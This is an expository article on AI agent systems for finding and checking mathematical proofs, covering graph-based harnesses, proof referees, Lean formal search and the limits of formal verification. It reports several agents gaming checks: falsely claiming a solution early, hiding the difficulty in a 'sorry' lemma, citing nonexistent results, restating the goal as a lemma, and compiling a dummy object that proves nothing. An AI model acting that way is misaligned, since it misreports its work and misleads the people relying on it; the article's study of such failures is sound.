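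Danus, a successor to Rethlas, replaces the file with a graph. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Danus*, define a fact as a statement together with a proof that the verifier has accepted. Arrows lead from each fact to every other fact whose proof relies on it. (Jihao Liu is the paper's first author; Shurui Liu, who wrote the notes on AI for mathematics, is a co-author.) For the theorem about 24, the graph could look like this:

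```
A: one of any 3 consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3 -----+
B: the product of 2 consecutive even numbers                |
   is a multiple of 8 --------------------------------------+--> the theorem
C: a multiple of both 3 and 8 is a multiple of 24 ----------+
```

Three agents could prove A, B and C at the same time. An agent that uses B needs only B's statement, so its context stays short however long the whole proof becomes. If B turns out to be wrong, Danus deletes B and everything that depends on it, in this case the theorem, and keeps A and C.

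Danus runs three kinds of agent on this graph:

- **The main agent** plans the search, assigns tasks, and drops lines of attack that are going nowhere. Every hour or two it summarizes the state of the search for a stronger and more expensive model and asks for strategic advice. It does no proofs, and the software gives it no way to add a fact.
- **The workers**, usually three to nine of them, each try to prove or refute one small claim at a time. Some run at a lower effort setting, to make the search more varied.
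- **The verifier** judges each submission with a fresh context. It can read the graph to check the facts that a proof cites.

Failed attempts, examples and plans go into a separate shared memory. Workers can consult it to avoid repeating one another's mistakes, but they cannot cite it in a proof. The search stops when the original statement, or its refutation, appears in the graph.

Without mathematical guidance, Danus solved a problem about the Matryoshka numbers 1, 2, 10, 72, 644 and so on. They start with a₁ = 1, and each later aₙ is the sum of (k + 1)·aₖ·aₙ₋ₖ for k from 1 to n − 1. Someone had conjectured from numerical evidence that aₙ grows like c · n! · n⁴, with c about 0.0054283. In about ninety minutes, five workers proved that aₙ/(n! · n⁴) converges to a constant between 0.00542831750 and 0.00542831848. The graph held 100 facts, and the proof used 37 of them.

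The largest run concerned matroids, abstract structures that capture which sets of vectors are independent. The task was to construct, for every matroid, a counterpart of the tangent bundle, an object that geometers attach to smooth shapes. Seven workers produced 3,157 facts in about five days. Liu and colleagues count 664 facts behind the theorem, in chains of up to 54, while Liu gives 499. By either count, the final proof does not use most of the 3,157.

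Such long chains depend heavily on the verifier. Suppose that each accepted fact has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and that one wrong fact invalidates the proof. With 664 facts and a 1% error rate, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99⁶⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. An error rate of 0.1% raises it to about 51%.

Liu and colleagues report only a handful of verifier errors across their six case studies. Most were due to faulty references, because the verifier assumes that cited results are correct. In one run, the workers relied on a published paper that defined "nilpotent" incorrectly. After a human expert noticed the error, Danus deleted 23 facts and the workers rebuilt the proof.

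Danus also said too early that it had solved the matroid problem. It had solved a version that allows fractions, whereas the original problem requires whole numbers. After the mathematicians pointed this out, Danus solved the original version. When the mathematicians checked the manuscript, they found that one lemma, though true, lacked a valid proof.

Turning a graph into a readable paper can introduce mistakes, because the author compresses steps and joins facts that do not quite fit together. Danus therefore submits the finished paper to the verifier as well. In one case, its first draft misstated a key lemma although the facts behind it were sound. The verifier rejected the draft, and Danus repaired it.

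### Keeping track of the routes

Pharos is a version of Danus rebuilt in September 2026 for stronger models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It keeps the graph of facts and adds a route board, a file in which the main agent records each possible strategy, or route, along with its status, the evidence for it and the obstacles found so far. Pharos tries techniques from the literature before inventing new ones. Each worker sees only the notes on its own route, because a model with several lines of work in one context tends to lose track of which one it is pursuing.

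Pharos also works with larger, harder facts. A worker spends one to two hours on each, compared with around ten minutes in Danus. Pharos can run numerical experiments within a computing budget, and it no longer consults an outside model.

Liu describes a run of Pharos on the Hartshorne conjecture, a statement in geometry that mathematicians had already proved. The task was to find an algebraic proof of a criterion that implies the conjecture. Pharos explored 7 routes, which it divided into 30 smaller ones, and verified 273 facts. The final proof combines two of the original routes and uses only four of the verified facts.

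### The same model with and without a harness

Liu compares these systems with the models they are built on. "Alone" here means the model's web interface at its strongest setting.

| Problem | Model alone | Model with harness | Time with harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocharacters | GPT-5.5 Pro: incorrect proof | Rethlas, GPT-5.5: solved | 44 min |
| Matroid polynomials | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: incomplete | Rethlas, GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample | 4 h 59 min |
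| Matroid tangent classes | GPT-5.5 Pro: no solution | Danus, GPT-5.5: solved | about 5 days |
| Manin constant | GPT-6 Astra: proof after many rounds of human guidance | Rethlas with OSVerify, GPT-6 Astra: proof without guidance | not reported |
| Hartshorne conjecture, new proof | GPT-6 Astra Pro: no solution despite expert guidance | Pharos, GPT-6 Astra: solved | 19 h 57 min |

A cocharacter is a map from the nonzero numbers of a number system into a group, such as a group of matrices, that preserves multiplication. The question was whether two cocharacters that become equivalent over a larger number system must already be equivalent over the original one, and for the groups considered, the answer is yes.

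The proof still had one faulty citation. Rethlas requires the generation agent to quote every outside theorem in full, and the theorem the proof needed was in a copyrighted book. The agent cited a survey instead, but the survey's version of the theorem leaves out the part the proof uses.

The problem about polynomials came from a 2017 conjecture that a certain polynomial, defined for every matroid, has only real roots. Rethlas found a matroid for which this fails. The mathematicians then turned the example into a general method and used it to refute a second conjecture, something Rethlas had not attempted.

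The people who built the systems also made these comparisons and chose which ones to show. The web interface got far less computing time than a team of agents working for days, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from better organization and how much from more computation. The choice of problems also favors the harness. The team tried Danus on the problem about tangent classes only after Ronnie Cheng, a mathematician who had just solved it, told Liu that GPT-5.5 Pro could not prove the results. On the Manin constant, Rethlas reproduced a result that people working with AI had already proved.

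The matroid tangent problem also allows a fairer comparison, between Danus and Rethlas, which ran the same worker and verifier models on the same prompt. Rethlas failed all three times, confusing closely related notions such as the version with fractions and the version with whole numbers. But Danus ran for longer with seven workers and consulted GPT-5.5 Pro 13 times, so more computation could explain part of the difference here too.

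### Does the harness still matter?

OpenAI's experience, however, seems to suggest that agents can find proofs without elaborate search machinery. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to the company, most of the results it released in October 2026 came from a single prompt to a single agent. In May, an OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's conjecture on how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. OpenAI stressed that this was a general-purpose model, without added machinery for searching through proof strategies.

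These successes show that a strong model can prove major results without an elaborate harness, but a harness may still help. Even a single agent has a simple one, since it works in a loop with tools. OpenAI's October results came from about 4,000 attempted problems, and at that scale a company can collect many proofs even if most attempts fail. A mathematician with one particular problem needs that attempt to work. OpenAI itself used a large swarm of agents in September for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with an added force.

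Liu expects the parts of a harness that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as step-by-step instructions, to become unnecessary as models improve. The move from Danus to Pharos supports this, because Danus's tiny tasks held stronger models back and Pharos dropped several of Danus's parts. Liu expects the parts that manage context, such as separate roles and a limit on what each agent reads, to last longer because some tasks will always be longer than a context window. This is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by giving a strong model equal computing time with and without those parts.

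Liu and colleagues found that when a solution needed an idea that no single model call proposed, adding workers to the harness only produced more shallow results. In one such case, a human expert had to suggest the method.

### Why model referees miss errors

A model that referees a whole proof has to check every step for a mistake, and most steps look fine. Asking it several times and counting the votes for rejection helps only up to a point, because if the model tends to overlook a particular error, more votes won't correct that. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, found that voting stopped improving after a few dozen judgments. A stricter rule, which rejects a proof if any one of 16 judgments is to reject it, caught more errors but also rejected too many correct proofs.

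A referee that rejects a correct proof may lose a discovery, while one that accepts a wrong proof wastes the time of the expert who reads it. One-sided verification sets a low limit on the share of correct proofs that the referee rejects, say 5%, and aims for the referee to reject as many wrong proofs as possible within that limit.

Let p be the share of candidate proofs that are correct, c the share of wrong proofs that the referee rejects, and f the share of correct proofs that it rejects. The number of proofs that experts must read for each correct one they find is then, on average,

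1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) / (p(1 − f))

If one candidate proof in 100 is correct, experts without a referee read an average of 100 proofs for each correct one they find. A referee that wrongly rejects 5% of correct proofs cuts this to about 68 if it rejects 36% of the wrong proofs, and to about 45 if it rejects 58%.

OSVerify, the system that Nie and colleagues built for this purpose, separates finding an error from confirming it. In the example about 24, a reader has to notice that the step from "a multiple of 4 and 6" to "a multiple of 24" is suspicious. Once somebody has pointed to that step, trying the number 12 settles the matter. OSVerify works in three stages:

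1. A proposer looks for errors in the whole solution, then in each half, then in each quarter. It always has the full solution in its context, so it does not mistake a step for a gap just because the justification is elsewhere.
2. A validator receives the solution and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is unreal, minor or substantial, meaning serious enough to invalidate the solution.
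3. OSVerify repeats each validation 16 times. The share of "substantial" answers is the error's score, and the solution's score is the highest among its errors. If that score reaches a set threshold, OSVerify rejects the solution.

Taking the highest score makes sense because one substantial error is enough to invalidate a proof. A validator keeps good proofs from being rejected over the proposer's false alarms.

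Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on three collections of mathematical solutions already known to be correct or incorrect. Putnam100 comes from a competition for university students, Hard2Verify contains model-written solutions that expert mathematicians had marked step by step, and FirstProof-Eval comes from First Proof, a set of problems from mathematicians' own research. The team used weak models, to imitate problems that are too hard for the model checking them, and gave them neither the reference solutions nor Lean. The table shows the percentage of wrong solutions each method rejected with gpt-oss-120b while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones.

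| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment of the whole solution | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| Voting, 16 judgments | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

A zero means the method could stay within the limit only by accepting everything. For the last row, the team trained the validator on examples of real and spurious errors. OSVerify also beat voting when both processed the same amount of text, so its advantage does not come only from more computation.

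These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose each rejection threshold on the same solutions they used for the test. A threshold chosen in advance could do worse on new solutions. The samples are also small. FirstProof-Eval has only 35 correct solutions, so a 5% limit on wrongful rejections allows only one. Even the trained version accepted more than a third of the wrong research-level proofs, so experts still have to read the proofs that pass.

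The team used OSVerify with stronger models to review eleven OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its field. In every preprint, it found a nontrivial mistake that OpenAI's own models had missed, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions of all eleven papers held after the corrections. Because every paper contained a mistake, the review does not measure how often OSVerify would report a mistake in a paper that has none.

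Liu describes a case in which GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture from 2022 and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error, which GPT-6 Pro repaired. Three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong with the new version, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

OSVerify can also replace the verification agent in Rethlas. With this change, Rethlas proved three open statements in the Langlands program, a set of conjectures connecting number theory with other parts of mathematics. Human experts confirmed the proofs.

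## How do agents search for proofs that a computer can check?

AI models that referee prose proofs can miss errors, but if an agent writes its proof in Lean, Lean checks every step. When a step does not follow, Lean rejects it, marks the line, and shows what is left to prove.

### What the agent works with

Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even, written out step by step instead of citing Mathlib:

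```
theorem odd_plus_odd (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + k + 1, by omega⟩
```

The last three lines are tactics, commands that each carry out a step of the proof. Before the first tactic, Lean displays this proof state:

```
a b : ℤ
ha : Odd a
hb : Odd b
⊢ Even (a + b)
```

The lines above the symbol ⊢ are the facts available, and the line that starts with ⊢ is the goal. The tactics then work as follows:

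- `obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha` unpacks the fact that a is odd. Lean replaces `ha` with a whole number m and the fact `hm : a = 2 * m + 1`. The goal does not change.
- `obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hb` does the same for b and gives `hk : b = 2 * k + 1`.
- `exact ⟨m + k + 1, by omega⟩` finishes the proof. In Mathlib, a number is even if it equals some r plus itself, and the agent proposes r = m + k + 1. That leaves the equation a + b = (m + k + 1) + (m + k + 1), which `omega`, a tactic for simple whole-number arithmetic, derives from `hm` and `hk`. Lean reports that no goals remain.

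If the agent had proposed m + k, Lean would have returned the error "omega could not prove the goal", and the agent could have tried another value. An agent can also write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Lean accepts the placeholder with a warning and checks the rest of the file, so the agent can test the outline of an argument before filling in the details.

An agent can start from the Lean statement and look for steps that Lean accepts, or it can write or receive a prose proof and translate it into Lean. Many systems combine the two.

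### Searching directly in Lean

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving as a game in which the position is the proof state, a move is a tactic, and the program wins when no goals remain. It learned by reinforcement learning, trying many moves and adjusting itself to favor those that led to wins. Lean checked the attempts automatically. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts translated the problems into formal languages. AlphaProof then worked on the non-geometry problems, and a companion system worked on the geometry. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score, according to Jiang and colleagues. Google DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in 2025.

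Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, combines formal search with lemmas that a language model proposes in prose. It reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 olympiad. According to Liu, it also translated several of GPT-5.2 Pro's proofs for Erdős problems into Lean in January 2026. Most early successes of formal proof search were competition problems or translations, which left open whether a search in Lean could settle unsolved problems.

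### The largest trial on open problems

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tested this on 353 Erdős problems, all those that volunteers had stated in Lean in the public collection Formal Conjectures by early February 2026. The team did not select problems for being easy, although those that are simple to state in Lean are probably overrepresented.

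The simplest agent in the study only alternates between a model and the checker:

1. It receives a Lean file that contains the theorem, with `sorry` where the proof should be.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file. After each edit, Lean compiles it and returns any errors.
3. When a working session ends without a complete proof, the model adds a comment on what it has learned, and the next session starts from that file.
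4. A separate program checks that the agent has not changed the theorem or slipped in an extra axiom.

Several copies of this loop run independently, and all of them stop when one succeeds.

The full agent adds two things. It can send a goal to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. It also keeps a shared database of unfinished proofs, as AlphaEvolve does with programs. Lean can't say which of two unfinished proofs is more promising, so a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks seven of them at a time. The agent converts the rankings into ratings like those of chess players, and picks its next starting point by the highest value of

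q + 0.2 · √V / (v + 1)

where q is the proof's rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, v is the number of times the agent has already started from it, and V is the total for all the top candidates. Suppose V is 100. A proof rated 0.6 that the agent has used nine times gets 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, while one rated 0.4 that it has used once gets 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. The formula therefore sends the agent back to neglected ideas before it settles on a favorite.

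The full agent solved 9 of the 353 problems, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. The nine belong to seven entries on the Erdős problems site, because two entries have two parts. One of the solved problems is a variant that Erdős did not pose.

Both parts of problem 12 had been open since 1970. The first asks for an infinite set in which no number divides the sum of two larger ones, and which contains at least some fixed multiple of √N of the numbers up to N, for every large N. The agent built the set out of widely separated blocks:

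- **Inside a block**, all numbers lie between some P and 1.1P. If b and c are both larger than a, then b + c is more than 2a and less than 3a, so a cannot divide it.
- **Across blocks**, the agent used remainders. Each block has its own odd prime F that divides every number in the block, while all numbers in later blocks leave remainder 1 when divided by F. If a is in the block and at least one of b and c comes later, b + c leaves remainder 1 or 2. So F does not divide b + c, and neither does a.

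The agent also made sure that no three numbers in a block were evenly spaced, though this was unnecessary for this argument. Its proof of the second part gives a much denser set and by itself implies the first part.

The team ran the same agent on conjectures from the OEIS, the online encyclopedia of integer sequences. From 2,649 open conjectures, Gemini chose 500 that looked interesting, not famous, and suitable for automated proof, and translated them into Lean. A software upgrade ruled out eight. To guard against mistranslation, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms of its sequence. It proved 44 of the remaining 492 conjectures, or 9%. This rate is higher than for the Erdős problems partly because of the selection, so it doesn't show that OEIS conjectures are generally easier.

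The agent could sometimes choose part of the theorem as well. For one optimization method, the researchers left the formula for the step sizes open, and the agent found a formula and proved that the method converges faster with it than anyone had shown.

### Was the elaborate agent necessary?

Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the basic agent on the nine solved Erdős problems, and it solved them all. The full agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine, nor did the basic agent solve any when the team replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with smaller models. The strength of the general model therefore mattered more than the search system around it.

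This comparison is limited because it covers only the nine problems the full agent had already solved. The basic agent might have solved some of the remaining 344, or it might have wasted a lot of money on them. The prices cover only successful attempts, so they leave out the cost of the 344 failures. They also leave out about $60 per problem for AlphaProof.

The team found that in the best failed attempts, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and left that lemma as `sorry`. Telling the model not to do this did not help. In other attempts, it marked a lemma as a known result from the literature when no such result existed. Such a citation might have persuaded a reader of a prose proof, but in Lean the `sorry` stayed visible.

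### Planning in prose, then writing Lean

LEAP, a Google system, uses a general model without a specialized prover. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) begins with evidence that writing Lean is harder for such models than finding the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given 128 attempts at each of the 60 olympiad-style problems in the paper's Lean-IMO-Bench, proved only 7 in Lean. It did no better when also given a correct prose proof.

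For each goal, LEAP first writes a prose proof, translates it into Lean, and revises the translation using Lean's error messages. If that fails, it proposes lemmas, has Lean check that the goal follows from them, and works on each lemma in the same way. LEAP stores the lemmas in a graph that allows several routes to one goal. For example, a proof that the product of four consecutive positive integers is a multiple of 24 could use one lemma showing that the product is a multiple of 3 and another showing that it is a multiple of 8. It could also use the fact that the product is 24 times the number of ways to choose four objects from n, where n is the largest of the four integers. Completing either route is enough, and a lemma proved for one can be used in the other.

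The table shows how many problems each system solved on this collection and in the 2025 Putnam competition.

| System | Putnam 2025 (of 12) | Lean-IMO-Bench, basic (of 30) | Lean-IMO-Bench, advanced (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no feedback | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Aristotle | 9 | 23 | 6 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 | 23 | 13 |
| AxiomProver | 12 | not tested | not tested |
| LEAP | 12 | 25 | 17 |

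The Putnam scores for Numina and for AxiomProver, a system from the company Axiom, are the developers' own figures. Kung and colleagues ran most of the other tests. LEAP ran for a total of 822 minutes on the Putnam problems, compared with 2,682 for AxiomProver and 3,889 for Numina, but the three systems used different models and settings.

Two experiments explain part of LEAP's score. When the researchers stopped it from sharing lemmas between routes, it solved 22 basic and 12 advanced problems instead of 25 and 17. When they removed the model that judges whether proposed lemmas are easier than the goal, LEAP failed all eight attempts at one Putnam problem. In one of those attempts, it proposed a lemma identical to the statement it was trying to prove. Tsoukalas and colleagues saw the same evasion, which Lean's compiler cannot catch because a statement does follow from itself.

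LEAP also proved the nine Erdős problems from the larger trial, without AlphaProof and without seeing the earlier proofs.

### Translating whole papers

LeanMarathon starts from a finished research paper. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, divide the work among four kinds of agent:

- One agent turns the paper into a Lean file of lemma statements, with `sorry` for every proof.
- A reviewer compares the main theorems in that file with the originals before anyone tries to prove them.
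- Workers each prove one lemma. They cannot change its statement or touch anyone else's, so many can work at once.
- A repair agent, which can read the paper, fixes statements that turn out to be wrong.

In three runs on two papers about Erdős problems, LeanMarathon formalized all seven main theorems and proved 258 lemmas and theorems along the way. The runs cost $189, $257 and $624. Aristotle failed on both papers, after more than 40 hours on one and more than 24 on the other. LeanMarathon also found and repaired a gap in one paper's proof, which used a bound at a point that its assumptions did not cover.

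An earlier version, whose repair agent could not see the paper, worked on one of the two for about twelve days. The agent invented machinery that the paper never used, and the run ended with 26 placeholders and none of the main theorems proved.

*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with separate agents for stating theorems and for proving them. On 143 theorems from theoretical computer science, nearly all of the system's Lean statements compiled, but an AI reviewer judged that only 57% or 62%, depending on the model, kept the original meaning. When given a Lean statement and a prose proof, the system completed about 83% of 248 proofs.

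They then turned to theorems from OpenAI's October 2026 release that had no complete Lean proof. Turing Agent finished three of them using DeepSeek's models. One concerns a growing list of random logical conditions, which eventually becomes impossible to satisfy. The theorem bounds how much the point at which this happens varies, and its proof needed 108 auxiliary results. Another was a much smaller achievement, because OpenAI had already formalized the central argument and the agent mainly had to connect it to the final statement.

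### What limits the method

An agent can use only what the Mathlib library contains or what it can build itself. Tsoukalas and colleagues succeeded mostly in combinatorics, optimization and number theory, where Mathlib is well developed. Zhang and colleagues tried LeanMarathon on OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, which relies on number theory that Mathlib mostly lacked. Their system does not let agents assume missing theorems as axioms, so the agent wrote a dummy object in place of the real one. The file compiled but proved nothing about the conjecture, and the run stalled when later steps needed properties the dummy lacked.

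Even where the basic definitions exist, prose proofs leave out many steps. LeanMarathon needed about 84 definitions, lemmas and theorems for an argument that took 62 lines in the paper. One "routine calculation" became 14 lemmas, and the phrase "an induction gives" became 22 pieces. Most of the extra work came from standard probability and analysis that the paper's readers would fill in without thinking.

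Computing time is also a constraint, because some automatic tactics search for a proof on their own and can run almost indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues at first switched off Lean's time limit, and single lemmas blocked whole runs. They had to restore the limit and instruct the workers to write more direct proofs. Turing Agent had similar timeouts when it expanded long sums, so it split the sums into separate lemmas.

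### How fast the library is growing

By late 2026, AI agents were formalizing entire fields. On 26 October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the result has about 43.1 million lines. The project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, reports 2.05 million declarations (definitions and theorems). The team found a problem in one published argument and worked around it.

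Nine days later, Axiom released a formalization of the Stacks Project, a reference work of roughly 7,500 pages on the foundations of algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) reports about 16 million lines and calls the result the largest integrated, reusable library of formalized mathematics. Both projects have more than 2,000 lines of Lean per page of source. Later in November, Axiom added the Weil conjectures, the foundations of cluster algebras and Faltings' theorem that many equations have only finitely many rational solutions.

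A long formalization does not always make the next one easier. Anthropic's AI-written Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem establishes the full theorem, but Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found that some of the proof's intermediate results cover only Frey curves, the special curves it uses. Anyone who needs the more general results in the cited papers would still have to formalize them. The Stacks Project library is more useful for later work because agents can import its definitions and theorems into new proofs.

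Formalization is also spreading to new results, though unevenly. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for all ten of the results it released in August 2026. Of its 722 papers from October, about 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The share was higher in theoretical computer science, where Chen and colleagues found that 99 of 121 problems had a complete Lean proof. Xena warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before people can rely on it.

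## What does a computer-checked proof settle, and what can still be wrong?

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, it has checked that one exact formal statement follows from certain definitions and axioms. It does not check whether the statement means what people think it means, whether the definitions are right, or whether the result is new or important. Readers also need to know which axioms the proof uses and whether the checking software has a bug.

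### True in Lean, false in ordinary arithmetic

In ordinary arithmetic, no number below 5 gives 0 when you subtract 5 from it. Yet Lean accepts this theorem:

```
theorem looks_false : ∃ n : ℕ, n < 5 ∧ n - 5 = 0 :=
  ⟨0, by decide⟩
```

The first line states that there is a natural number n with n < 5 and n − 5 = 0, and the second line proves it with n = 0. The natural numbers in Lean are 0, 1, 2 and so on, so they don't include −5. Subtraction still has to return a natural number, and Lean's designers made it stop at zero, so n − 5 is 0 for every n below 5. If you replace ℕ with ℤ, the integers, the statement becomes false. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, because the theorem is true of Lean's subtraction on natural numbers, and the mistake is to read the minus sign as ordinary subtraction.

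The same slip can make a famous problem easy. The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Someone might write it in Lean like this:

```
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ N < p ∧ N < q ∧
    p ≠ q ∧ (p - q)^2 ≤ 4
```

In words, for every N there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, with (p − q)² at most 4. In ordinary arithmetic this is the twin prime conjecture, because two different primes above 2 are both odd and so differ by at least 2. In Lean, you can take any two different primes above N and call the smaller one p. Then p − q is 0, so the condition holds. The proof needs only Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Writing the condition as q = p + 2 removes the problem.

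Division causes similar trouble. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes someone who wants to formalize 3/2 = 1.5 but forgets to specify the type of the numbers. Lean may then treat them as natural numbers, for which division rounds down, and the statement becomes 3/2 = 1, which is provable.

Other common ways to mistranslate a statement include leaving out assumptions and misplacing quantifiers. Mathematicians often omit an assumption that every reader would supply. For example, "there is always a prime between n and 2n" is a theorem for every n above 1. A literal translation also covers n = 0 and n = 1, where it fails, so an agent could disprove the translation in one line even though the theorem is true. Quantifiers are phrases such as "for every" and "there is", and their order matters. It is true that for every number there is a larger prime, but swapping the quantifiers gives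 the false statement that there is a prime larger than every number.

Yanahama and Sannai cite a 2025 report in which Alexeev described numerous mistranslations found while formalizing the Erdős problems in Lean. Some mixed up variables or boundary cases, some left out an assumption that the original took for granted, and some turned the question into a different one.

### Definitions that nobody has tested

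A statement can be wrong even if every word in it looks right, because the meaning of the words depends on definitions. Many people have used and corrected the definitions in Mathlib, but in a new project, perhaps only the agent that wrote the definitions has read them.

A Lean file can compile without any sign that it concerns a number that doesn't exist, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. Let n be the least natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, and let r = 1/(n + 1). No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so r does not exist either. But Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean then proves that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

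One way to test a definition is to prove facts that should follow from it, as the Google DeepMind agent had to do for its integer sequences. A definition of "prime", for instance, should include 2, 3 and 5 and exclude 1 and 4.

Checking faithfulness with other AI models is less reliable. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into a library of 45,000 Lean declarations, and it checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with AI models. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who then read parts of the library. Jack McCarthy looked at a book in which Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry, the project had proved the results that Mathlib already contained and failed on everything else.

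### Axioms and the software underneath

Every proof starts from axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most of Mathlib relies on three standard ones:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that is not empty.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when they count 1 and 13 as the same hour on a clock.

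A project could declare an unproved conjecture as another axiom and derive a theorem from it. The kernel would accept the proof, but the proof would establish the theorem only if the conjecture is true. A `sorry` in any lemma that a theorem uses also counts as an axiom, named `sorryAx`. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on.

*Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, a formalization of theorems about generalized solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, shows how to report such a check. Its documentation states that all four main theorems rely only on the three standard axioms, and it lists what the project does not prove, including that the solutions are smooth or unique.

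Beyond the axioms, a reader has to trust Lean's logic and the programs that implement it, known as the trusted base. The kernel is small so that experts can examine it closely, but it is still a program, and in July 2026 it turned out to have a serious bug. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post by skybrian, reproduces the Lean team's account. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture with no `sorry`. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1, you eventually reach 1. The "disproof" was invalid because it exploited the bug. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and the Lean team released a fix within an hour.

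According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have the same bug, but it had a different one, which its developers had recently fixed. Kumar showed that a single file could exploit both. A second checker therefore makes it much less likely, but not impossible, that a false theorem gets through.

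Ordinary proofs are very unlikely to run into a bug like this. The risk is greater when an agent keeps changing its code until Lean accepts it, because the agent may come across a trick that nobody intended.

### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow led to two disputes. One was about whether the theorem answered the right question, and the other was about whether Lean had checked the human-readable proof.

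The Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem allows four answers, A to D. A and B state that a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space or in a space that repeats periodically. C and D state that for some smooth starting flow and smooth outside force, no smooth solution exists for all time. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI (2026) announced on 8 September that its agents had proved C and D. For every positive viscosity (a measure of a fluid's internal friction), the main theorem gives a smooth force that acts on a fluid initially at rest and makes its speed grow without limit as time approaches 1, while its kinetic energy stays below a fixed bound.

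Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed eligible for the prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". Liu explains that mathematicians expected the version with a force to be much easier than the one without, and considered it less interesting. They mostly wanted to know whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. A Lean statement can match the official wording of C and still leave that question open. In November, Alpöge posted a proof of breakdown without a force, with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines.

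Bastounis and colleagues raised a different objection, questioning whether Lean has checked OpenAI's 166-page prose proof. They accept the theorem, writing, "The Lean code merely tells us that the theorem is correct", although Liu describes their objection as a dispute about whether the formal statement captures the informal one. Readers might easily assume that Lean has checked the prose proof, because the page for OpenAI's code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes it as a formalization of the results in the prose papers.

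A Lean proof may use a different argument from the prose proof it was meant to translate, because an AI system usually keeps revising its code until the kernel accepts it as a proof of the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean confirmed the theorem even though the prose proof was wrong.

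They then compared OpenAI's prose with its Lean code and described two mismatches in detail. The first is in Lemma 8.6, which solves an equation by splitting a function F into waves. Each wave has a label k, a pair of whole numbers, and dividing each wave's size by a number that can be as small as about 1/(1 + |k|) gives the solution φ.

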